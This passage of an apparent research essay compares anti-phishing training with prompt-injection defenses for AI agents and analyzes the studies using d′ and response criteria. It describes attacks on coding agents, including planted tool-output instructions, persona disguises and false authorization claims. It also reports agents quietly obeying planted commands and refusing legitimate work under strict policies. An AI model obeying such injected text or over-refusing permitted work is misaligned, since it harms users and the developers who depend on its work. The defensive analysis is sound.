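The strongest case for training comes from *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024), which pooled 69 studies of security training. On average, training improved outcomes by 0.75 standard deviations. People evidently learn what the courses teach, since the gain was largest (1.02) for things that may lead to safer behavior, such as knowledge and attitudes. It is less clear that they use what they learn. The gain for behavior itself was 0.36, with a 95% interval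 from −0.09 to 0.80, so the true effect could be substantial or absent.

Attention may explain part of this difference. Ho and colleagues note that many of the favourable studies took place in laboratories, where volunteers spent far longer on the material (15 minutes in one study). Workplace training might work if people gave it that much time, although Rozema and Davis's results from compulsory courses are evidence against this.

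The year-long study by Tóth and colleagues also examined the long-term effect of training. They sent the first simulated emails before any mandatory training, to establish a baseline, and never sent anyone the same template twice. But they describe no untrained comparison group, and click rates in the hospital trial varied so much between emails that a change over time in their study could come from the choice of emails rather than the training.

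Most anti-phishing courses teach rules, such as checking the sender's address, but it might also help to teach people to pay attention to a message's context and hold off judging it if it seems suspicious. Jensen, Dinger and colleagues (2017) compared this mindfulness training with training in rules in *Training to Mitigate Phishing Attacks Using Mindfulness Techniques*. They trained 355 students and staff at an American university and sent them all phishing emails ten days later. The people with mindfulness training were better at avoiding the attack. However, all the participants already received regular advice based on rules, so the mindfulness group may have benefited partly from hearing something new.

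### Discrimination and suspicion

People may click less after training because they have become better at telling phishing from genuine email, or because they have become more suspicious of all email. Signal detection theory measures these two changes separately, using the share of phishing emails a person flags (H) and the share of genuine emails they flag by mistake (F).

The theory assumes that each message seems suspicious to the reader to some degree, and that the reader flags it if the suspicion passes a threshold. Bad messages seem more suspicious on average, but some good messages seem more suspicious than some bad ones. In the simplest version, suspicion follows a bell curve for each kind of message, and both curves have the same width. H and F are then enough to calculate how far apart the curves are and where the threshold lies.

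The distance between the curves is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which measures discrimination:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A person who flags good and bad messages equally often has a d′ of 0, however many they flag.

The position of the threshold is the response criterion, c:

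c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

When c is 0, the threshold lies halfway between the two curves. The higher c is, the more suspicious a message must seem before the person flags it.

Suppose employees flag 60% of phishing emails and 10% of genuine ones before a course, and 75% and 20% afterwards. The last row of the table shows what would have happened if they had caught the same 75% of phishing emails while still flagging only 10% of genuine ones.

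| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 60% | 10% | 0.25 | −1.28 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| After the course | 75% | 20% | 0.67 | −0.84 | 1.52 | 0.08 |
| With better discrimination | 75% | 10% | 0.67 | −1.28 | 1.96 | 0.30 |

The course left d′ almost unchanged at about 1.5, while c fell from 0.51 to 0.08. The employees became warier but no better at telling phishing emails from legitimate ones. The course would look like a success in a trial that counted only responses to phishing, because the share of phishing emails that people missed fell from 40% to 25%. The employees in the last row, who did get better at telling the two apart, would have exactly the same result in that trial.

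In an inbox with 20 phishing emails and 1,000 genuine ones, people who took the course would catch 15 phishing emails instead of 12 but wrongly flag 200 genuine emails instead of 100. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. At the company that Lain and colleagues studied, employees reported 7,191 emails that were not part of the test, and about half of these were harmless. An automatic filter sorted most of the reports, so IT staff had to examine only about 1.5 a day. Wariness created little work for this company, at least when it led people to report emails. It would have done more harm if employees had ignored genuine requests from customers or colleagues.

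### Studies that measured both

Few training studies have measured both discrimination and the response criterion. *Learning Not to Take the Bait* (Nguyen, 2018) provides the best evidence that training can improve discrimination. In the experiment, 453 undergraduates received training in either mindfulness or rules, then sorted emails into phishing and genuine. They also received simulated phishing emails one and eight weeks later and repeated the sorting test after ten weeks. The mindfulness group was better at telling the two kinds of email apart and was also more cautious, so either change could explain why it was less susceptible to the simulated attacks.

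The improvement in discrimination faded about as fast as the effect of training in rules. Some students kept practicing after they had learned the material. They were less susceptible to phishing and more cautious than the others, but Nguyen does not list better discrimination among the benefits. In *Learning not to take the bait*, Nguyen, Jensen and Day (2023) explain that extra practice is meant to make the skill automatic so that it lasts longer.

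Employees typically forget anti-phishing training within one to six months, according to *Phish me once shame on you phish me twice shame on me*. In the paper's eight-month study of more than 8,000 employees, people remembered more with an expanding training schedule than with a constant one.

*Phishing in Dark Waters* (Martin, 2019) measured discrimination and the response criterion at the Texas Department of Transportation. Training that gave employees information made them less susceptible to phishing, but training that tried to frighten them did not. The informational training affected discrimination and the response criterion differently, so a single measure of susceptibility would have missed part of its effect. The study was quasi-experimental, so it is less certain that the training caused the changes.

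Caution can also protect people who are poor at recognizing phishing. *Can We Fight Social Engineering Attacks By Social Means?* (Nicholson, Coventry and Briggs, 2017) cites an experiment by Canfield and colleagues in which people were poor at telling phishing emails from genuine ones but usually chose a safe action for the phishing emails, such as deleting them. A person who deletes anything doubtful will avoid many attacks but will also lose some genuine messages.

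### Highlighting the sender

Nicholson and colleagues tried to help people tell phishing emails from genuine ones without any training. They asked 281 people recruited online to sort 18 emails, 6 of which were phishing. For one group, they highlighted the sender's name and address and the time of the message. A second group saw how many of the recipient's colleagues had received the same email, and a third saw both.

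Highlighting the sender raised average d′ from 0.59 to 0.98. For someone who leans towards neither answer, this means judging about 69% of emails correctly instead of about 62%. People took about 20 seconds to decide on each email with or without the highlighting. The number of colleagues did not significantly improve d′.

The researchers report that highlighting did not make people more inclined to call emails phishing in general. They measured this with β (beta), an alternative to c. As with c, a lower β means that people flag messages more readily. Average β fell from 1.90 to 1.47, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.153). With only about 65 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate increase in suspicion.

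Nicholson and colleagues seem to have used a more lenient test for discrimination (d′) than for suspicion (β). Their p-value of 0.020 for the gain in d′ matches a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement. A two-sided test, which they apparently used for β, would give about 0.04. The improvement in discrimination is still the clearer result, but the evidence that suspicion stayed the same is weak.

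The researchers made sure that every phishing email contained a visible clue that the highlighting could draw attention to, either in the details at the top, such as an address that didn't match the sender's name, or in a link whose real destination the reader could see. People often overlooked these clues. But if an attacker writes from a colleague's real account, the name and address are genuine, and highlighting them could make the email look more trustworthy.

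## Do the lessons of anti-phishing training carry over to agents?

Anti-phishing training often fails because employees skip it or forget it. A language model can't do either in the same way, because it processes all the text it receives and its weights (the stored numbers that training adjusts) don't fade with time. Agents should therefore be easier to teach than people. But as with employees, a lesson may make an agent warier without making it better at telling planted messages from genuine ones.

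### Skipped lessons and forgetting

Employees can close a training page without reading it. Training a model, by contrast, changes every copy of it, and advice in the system prompt reaches the model at every step.

Advice can still get lost before it reaches the model when it has to fit in a limited space. In *SKILLSHIELD*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put up to 10,000 characters of security advice in the system prompts of coding agents and gave the agents harmful requests, such as running a destructive command. Averaged over six models, 67.4% of the requests succeeded without advice. Advice about a single class of attack lowered the rate for that class to 14.5%. The rate was 36.2% when the same space had to cover a group of related classes, and 43.6% when it had to cover all of them.

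Much of this loss occurred because the model that wrote the broader documents dropped useful details when it merged notes on many attacks. When the researchers instead joined each group's single-class documents and cut the result to the same length, the rate fell from 36.2% to 26.5%.

An agent's training can also wear off, but through further training rather than time. Wu and colleagues cite research in which further training on harmless material weakened a model's safety training. Within a session, an agent may instead become too cautious. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* lists "caution that builds up" among the behaviors that developers may need to correct.

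Training every copy of a model at once has a drawback too, because the copies share their weaknesses. Employees differ, so a single email rarely fools most of them, and even the hospital's most successful one got clicks from less than a third of recipients. Fu and colleagues connected ten separate agents to an attacker-controlled service, which sent each agent one of ten different attacks. On average, between 8.5 and 9.9 of the ten agents complied, depending on the model.

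### Lists of warning signs

Most anti-phishing courses teach employees a list of warning signs. Developers similarly use known attacks to train or advise models, but a model that learns to resist one kind of attack may stay vulnerable to others. Wu and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they wrote advice for DeepSeek-V3.2 that left out one class of attack, then tested the model on that class. The attacks succeeded 43.9% of the time, compared with 79.0% without any advice and 34.1% when the advice covered the class.

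Disguising the requests with invented personas, hypothetical scenarios, or key words hidden in pictures made of text characters was more effective. Up to 31.2% of disguised attacks succeeded even against advice about a single class, two to three times as many as with the original wording.

Wu and colleagues also compared lists of concrete signs, such as commands and file paths, with general principles for recognising harmful intent. A model derived the principles from successful attacks. In two experiments, people who learned to pay attention to context did better than people who learned rules, which is some reason to expect principles to work better than lists. But principles covering a group of related attacks gave little protection against personas, which raised the attack success rate from 35.4% to 52.1%.

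Principles also caused more false alarms than lists. Models given lists refused an average of 0.11–0.14% of 731 ordinary programming tasks. Qwen3-Coder-Next refused 16.3% of the tasks when given one set of principles, compared with 0.27% when given a list covering the same attacks. The researchers suggest this is because ordinary tasks rarely contain the specific commands on a list but often share the broader features that principles describe.

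These refusal rates don't show how an agent would treat harmless tool output, because the tests gave the models only descriptions of tasks. The harmful requests also came as the user's own task rather than through a tool. Counting refusals can also miss a loss of ability. With one set of principles, GPT-oss-120B refused only 0.1% of harmful requests but completed only 7.4%. It tried and failed at nearly all the others. Advice that causes such failures could also make a model fail at useful tasks.

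### Reminders in the system prompt

At the Swiss company, a warning email worked better than a training page. A developer can similarly warn an agent in the system prompt that tool output may contain planted instructions, but the agents in Tenet's tests ran the planted command despite such a warning.

Nguyen and colleagues got much better results in their INFUSE benchmark when they gave five of the smaller models explicit instructions to resist injection. They tested the models with 20 attacks on the tasks where agents were most vulnerable, and the average attack success rate fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. The effect on task completion varied by model. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score rose by 42.4 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 8.6, while Gemma 3 12B's fell by 16.9.

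The gains probably came from agents that stopped wasting steps on the attacker's instructions. The benchmark's count of attack-free runs matches one undefended run per model and task, so agents given the extra instructions seem to have been tested only under attack. The results therefore don't show how much useful work the extra instructions would prevent when there is no attack.

Fu and colleagues did measure how often agents fail to carry out harmless requests. They paired each malicious message with a harmless one that arrived through the same failing test and asked for a similar action for a legitimate purpose. The pairs make it possible to calculate discrimination (d′) and the response criterion (c), as for people sorting emails. In the table, H is the share of malicious requests that the agent did not carry out, and F is the same share for harmless requests.

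| Model and prompt | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, general warning | 5.3% | 0% | about 1.1 | about 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, detailed policy | 94.0% | 39.3% | 1.83 | −0.64 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, general warning | 34.0% | 11.3% | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, detailed policy | 88.7% | 79.3% | 0.39 | −1.01 |

(The first row is approximate because the formulas don't work when F is exactly zero, so the calculation adds half a case to each count.)

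With the detailed policy, both models were far more likely to treat requests as malicious. GPT-5.4-mini became no better at telling malicious requests from harmless ones. Its d′, which measures that ability, fell by half, although with about 150 trials of each kind the fall could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have improved, but it refused or failed to complete 39% of the harmless requests, whereas it had completed all of them with the general warning.

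GPT-5.4-mini's remaining ability to tell malicious requests from harmless ones came entirely from one of the ten attacks. That attack was an instruction to rebuild the project and repeat a test up to 100 times, which wastes computing resources. The policy prohibited such retry loops, and both models resisted the attack every time while completing every harmless counterpart. On the other nine attacks, GPT-5.4-mini carried out 12.6% of the malicious requests and 11.9% of the harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still distinguished between them, carrying out 6.7% of the malicious requests and 56.3% of the harmless ones. A rule worked well when the attack contained a pattern that legitimate messages lack, but badly when the same action could be either legitimate or harmful.

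The general warning had a small effect at most. In the test with ten connected agents, the attack success rate fell from 84.7% without the warning to 66.0% with it on GPT-5.4-mini, and from 98.0% to 94.7% on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Nguyen and colleagues' attacks were probably easier to recognise because many asked for things unrelated to the user's task, such as creating an administrator account. Fu and colleagues disguised theirs as steps needed to repair the test. A reminder can help a reader who would recognise the attack on a closer look, but it can't do much when the attack looks like a normal part of the job.

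### Labels that show the source

Highlighting the sender helped people tell phishing emails from genuine ones. Developers can do the same for agents by labelling each piece of text with its source.

Nguyen and colleagues put markers around all tool output to identify the kind of text, such as file contents. The markers lowered attack success for all five models, by an average of 32.5 points, though task completion scores fell by 18.3 points for Gemma 3 12B and 3.6 for GPT-4o-mini. But an agent can't use these markers to tell a planted sentence from a genuine one in the same file. In the Sentry case, real and fake error reports would have had the same marker.

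Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, tested labels that do distinguish trusted sources from untrusted ones. They had five open models choose the next action in 450 tasks. They added a statement to each task and labeled it as coming from either a trusted current record or an untrusted external source, keeping the statement's wording the same.

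Changing the label changed what the model did in 5.4% of cases when the statement contradicted the correct action, and in 1.7% when the statement supported it. For contradictory statements, changing the label from trusted to untrusted corrected 4.0% of decisions and made 1.2% wrong. So the models did use the label, mostly in the right direction, but it seldom made a difference. Contradictory statements labeled as coming from an untrusted source still raised the error rate from 6.7% to 9.5%.

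Without a written policy about which sources could decide an action, these models made errors in 14.9% of cases with an untrusted contradictory statement and 15.9% of cases with a trusted one. The policy lowered these rates to 9.5% and 12.2%, but the share of decisions that depended on the trust label hardly changed (from 5.1% to 5.4%). Most of the benefit therefore came from resisting contradictory statements in general. The policy may have helped the models use the label a little, since the gap between the two error rates grew from 1.0 to 2.7 percentage points.

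Other labels indicate that a sender can be trusted. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which an agent read a claim, such as that someone had approved an expense, and decided whether to make the payment. Each task had one version in which the claim was true and one in which it was false, but the agent saw the same text in both.

In one study, researchers compared unsigned claims with claims from an authenticated sender who had delegated authority to approve the action. When the sender was authenticated and had this authority, Claude Sonnet 5 acted on false claims more often, by 33.3 to 41.7 points depending on the set-up, and so did Nemotron 3 Super, by 33.3 to 37.5 points. Both models also acted on true claims more often, by similar amounts.

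The label shifted the response criterion but left discrimination at about zero. It could hardly have improved discrimination, because no reader can tell two identical texts apart. Relying more on authenticated claims is sensible if such claims are usually true, which the experiment wasn't designed to test. It does show that the label increases reliance on false claims as much as on true ones.

A second study used a label that presented the sender's identity as verified but gave the sender no authority to approve anything. With this label, Nemotron stopped acting on claims altogether. Its rate of acting on false claims fell from 50% to 0%, but its rate on true claims also fell, by 56.7 points, so the label was a weaker defence than the result on false claims alone suggests. The effect may not have come from the identity information, because irrelevant metadata in the same format also changed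 Nemotron's behaviour, raising its rate to 83.3% for both true and false claims. The identity label made no difference to Claude Sonnet 5, which never acted on the false claims, or to Llama 4 Maverick, which acted on 98.3% of them.

### What AI developers report

Developers publish some of their test results in system cards, which report on a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. So a model that resists injection on a benchmark isn't necessarily sceptical of claims of authority in general.

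In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. But its scores on safety tests for coding and computer use fell between those of two earlier models. According to Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised the report, adaptive attacks, which the attacker adjusts to get past the model's defences, succeeded 0.41% of the time against Mythos 5 on coding tasks, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8.

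This is a large improvement, but the tests allowed 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the rate for a single attempt and the attempts were independent, an attacker with 200 tries would succeed at least once 56% of the time, or 99% of the time against Opus 4.8. The true figures should be lower, because real attempts are not independent. If one attack fails in a scenario, similar ones will probably fail there too. But a low rate per attempt gives limited protection when it is easy to try again, as with a public error tracker.

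NeuralTrust, a company that sells security for AI agents, describes a similar weakness in OpenAI's results for the three GPT-5.6 models. The models scored 0.999 or 1.000, where 1 is perfect, on known attacks that arrived through connectors to outside services. They scored between 0.897 and 0.946 on a harder set involving search and function calls. The models may have memorised the known attacks, or the gap may only reflect the second set's difficulty.

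Lower attack rates are an improvement only if agents still act on genuine messages. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists injection better than Sonnet 4.6. In tests of cybersecurity requests in Claude Code, it also refused malicious requests much more reliably, but it refused more legitimate ones, so at least part of that change was greater caution. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones, which suggests that it distinguishes between them better. Both refusal comparisons concern requests from users, not text from tools.

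There is less evidence on how agents treat harmless tool text. In one example from Leong's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated a harmless maintenance note as suspicious. In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), seven of 30 injection attacks succeeded on Codex (23.3%) and five of 30 on Claude Code (16.7%), a difference too small to show that Claude Code is safer. Claude Code also lost a substantial amount of useful work.

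### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very good reader raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 tool outputs is malicious and that a model flags 95% of the malicious ones and 2% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 outputs, it flags 95 of the 100 malicious ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of its 2,093 flags, or about 4.5%, are correct.

In general, if p is the share of outputs that are malicious, the share of flags that are right is:

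pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

The table applies this formula to the same model with different shares of malicious output.

| Malicious outputs | Flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98% |
| 1 in 10 | 84% |
| 1 in 100 | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% |

This model would look almost perfect on a benchmark with equal numbers of attacks and harmless messages. Its d′ is 3.7, far higher than that of the people who sorted emails or the agents that Fu and colleagues tested. Yet even if it caught every attack, only 4.8% of its flags would be correct, because it raises so many false alarms. To make half its flags correct while still catching 95% of attacks, it would have to flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless outputs. If it kept the same d′ and only became less ready to flag, half its flags could be correct, but it would catch only about 69% of attacks.

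Whether 4.5% is acceptable depends on what a flag triggers. The model raises about 21 false alarms for each attack it catches. If a flag makes the agent check whether the project already lists a package, 21 unnecessary checks are worth doing to protect a developer's credentials. If a flag makes the agent ignore the message, it loses 2% of the genuine information it needs. If a flag interrupts the developer, a repair job with 50 tool outputs would cause about one needless interruption, and developers might soon approve every request without reading it.

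### What a test of calibrated trust should measure

An agent has calibrated trust if it relies on messages more when they are more reliable. An attack success rate alone can't show whether it does. A test needs malicious messages and harmless ones that match them in form and request similar actions, as in Fu and colleagues' experiment. It should report d′ and c, or at least both error rates.

The test should also record what the agent did, as results from the INFUSE benchmark show. GPT-5 obeyed planted instructions in 26.3% of attacked runs but completed the user's task in 94.3%. It often carried out the planted instructions as if they were part of the job, so a user who checked only the finished work might notice nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an attack success rate of only 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating this as resistance, because a spending limit had cut its runs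 short. A single success rate doesn't distinguish between an agent that refuses, asks the user, overlooks the message, runs out of budget, or tries and fails.

Some of the attacks in the matched pairs should be new, since an agent could otherwise tell the attack from the legitimate message in each pair by recognising attacks it had seen in training. The test should also vary a source's reliability while keeping its message the same. For example, an agent might receive the same suggested fix from three sources whose earlier fixes had worked 95%, 60% and 10% of the time, and be able to look up those records. A calibrated agent would follow the first source most often and the third least often. If an agent followed all three equally, or responded only to the word "verified", its trust would not depend on reliability. This test would also avoid the limitation in Zhu and colleagues' experiment,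 where nothing the agent could see distinguished the true claims from the false ones.

Finally, the results should include the share of flags that are correct at a realistic rate of attack. Nobody seems to know that rate for coding agents, and it probably differs greatly between a private build system and a public error tracker, so researchers could report this share for several attack rates.

### When to check something other than the text

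If an attacker can write exactly what an honest source would write, reading the message more carefully won't expose the attack, and any check has to use information from outside the message. In Bronder's study, a reliable lookup tool eliminated wrong answers. Having a second model read the same text is less promising. On INFUSE's most vulnerable tasks, attacks still succeeded about 44% of the time when two safety models screened text for the agent, compared with 14.3% when the defense was instructions in the agent's own prompt.

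Some checks don't depend on any model's judgement. Zhu and colleagues gave agents approvals with invalid signatures. Nemotron asked to go ahead in 52.1% of cases and Llama in 54.2%, but a program that verified the signatures blocked every request, as its design guaranteed. Blocking a request doesn't have to end the job. After 257 blocked requests, the agents received an up-to-date record and chose a safe next step every time.

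Such a program can confirm who approved an action, but not whether the claims they approved were true. In a simulated attack, false claims passed the check when the attacker controlled enough authorised signers. An email from a colleague's hijacked account causes the same problem for people. Someone still has to judge whether a suggested fix makes sense, and a capable model may do this better than a fixed rule.

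Outside checks work best when a program can recognise the dangerous action, such as sending a secret to a new address. According to Blockchain News, OpenAI's Safe Url feature detects when an agent is about to send data from a conversation to a third party, then either shows the user the data and asks for confirmation or blocks the action. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that software check every tool call against the user's permissions and that a person approve any use of credentials. Fu and colleagues proposed but did not test limits that depend on where a message came from. For example, messages from a test service could explain why a test failed but could not lead the agent to read a developer's keys.

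Checking actions can also make a reader's flags more useful. Suppose that every malicious output in the earlier example leads the agent to attempt a sensitive action, and that only 1% of harmless outputs do. If the software interrupts the developer only when the model flags the message and the agent attempts such an action, false alarms fall from 1,998 to about 20. The software still catches 95 attacks, so about 83% of interruptions are justified. This assumes that the model is no more likely to flag a harmless message when it leads to a sensitive action. Fu and colleagues' results suggest that it is more likely to, since their policy often blocked legitimate work involving credentials and permissions, so the real figure would be lower.
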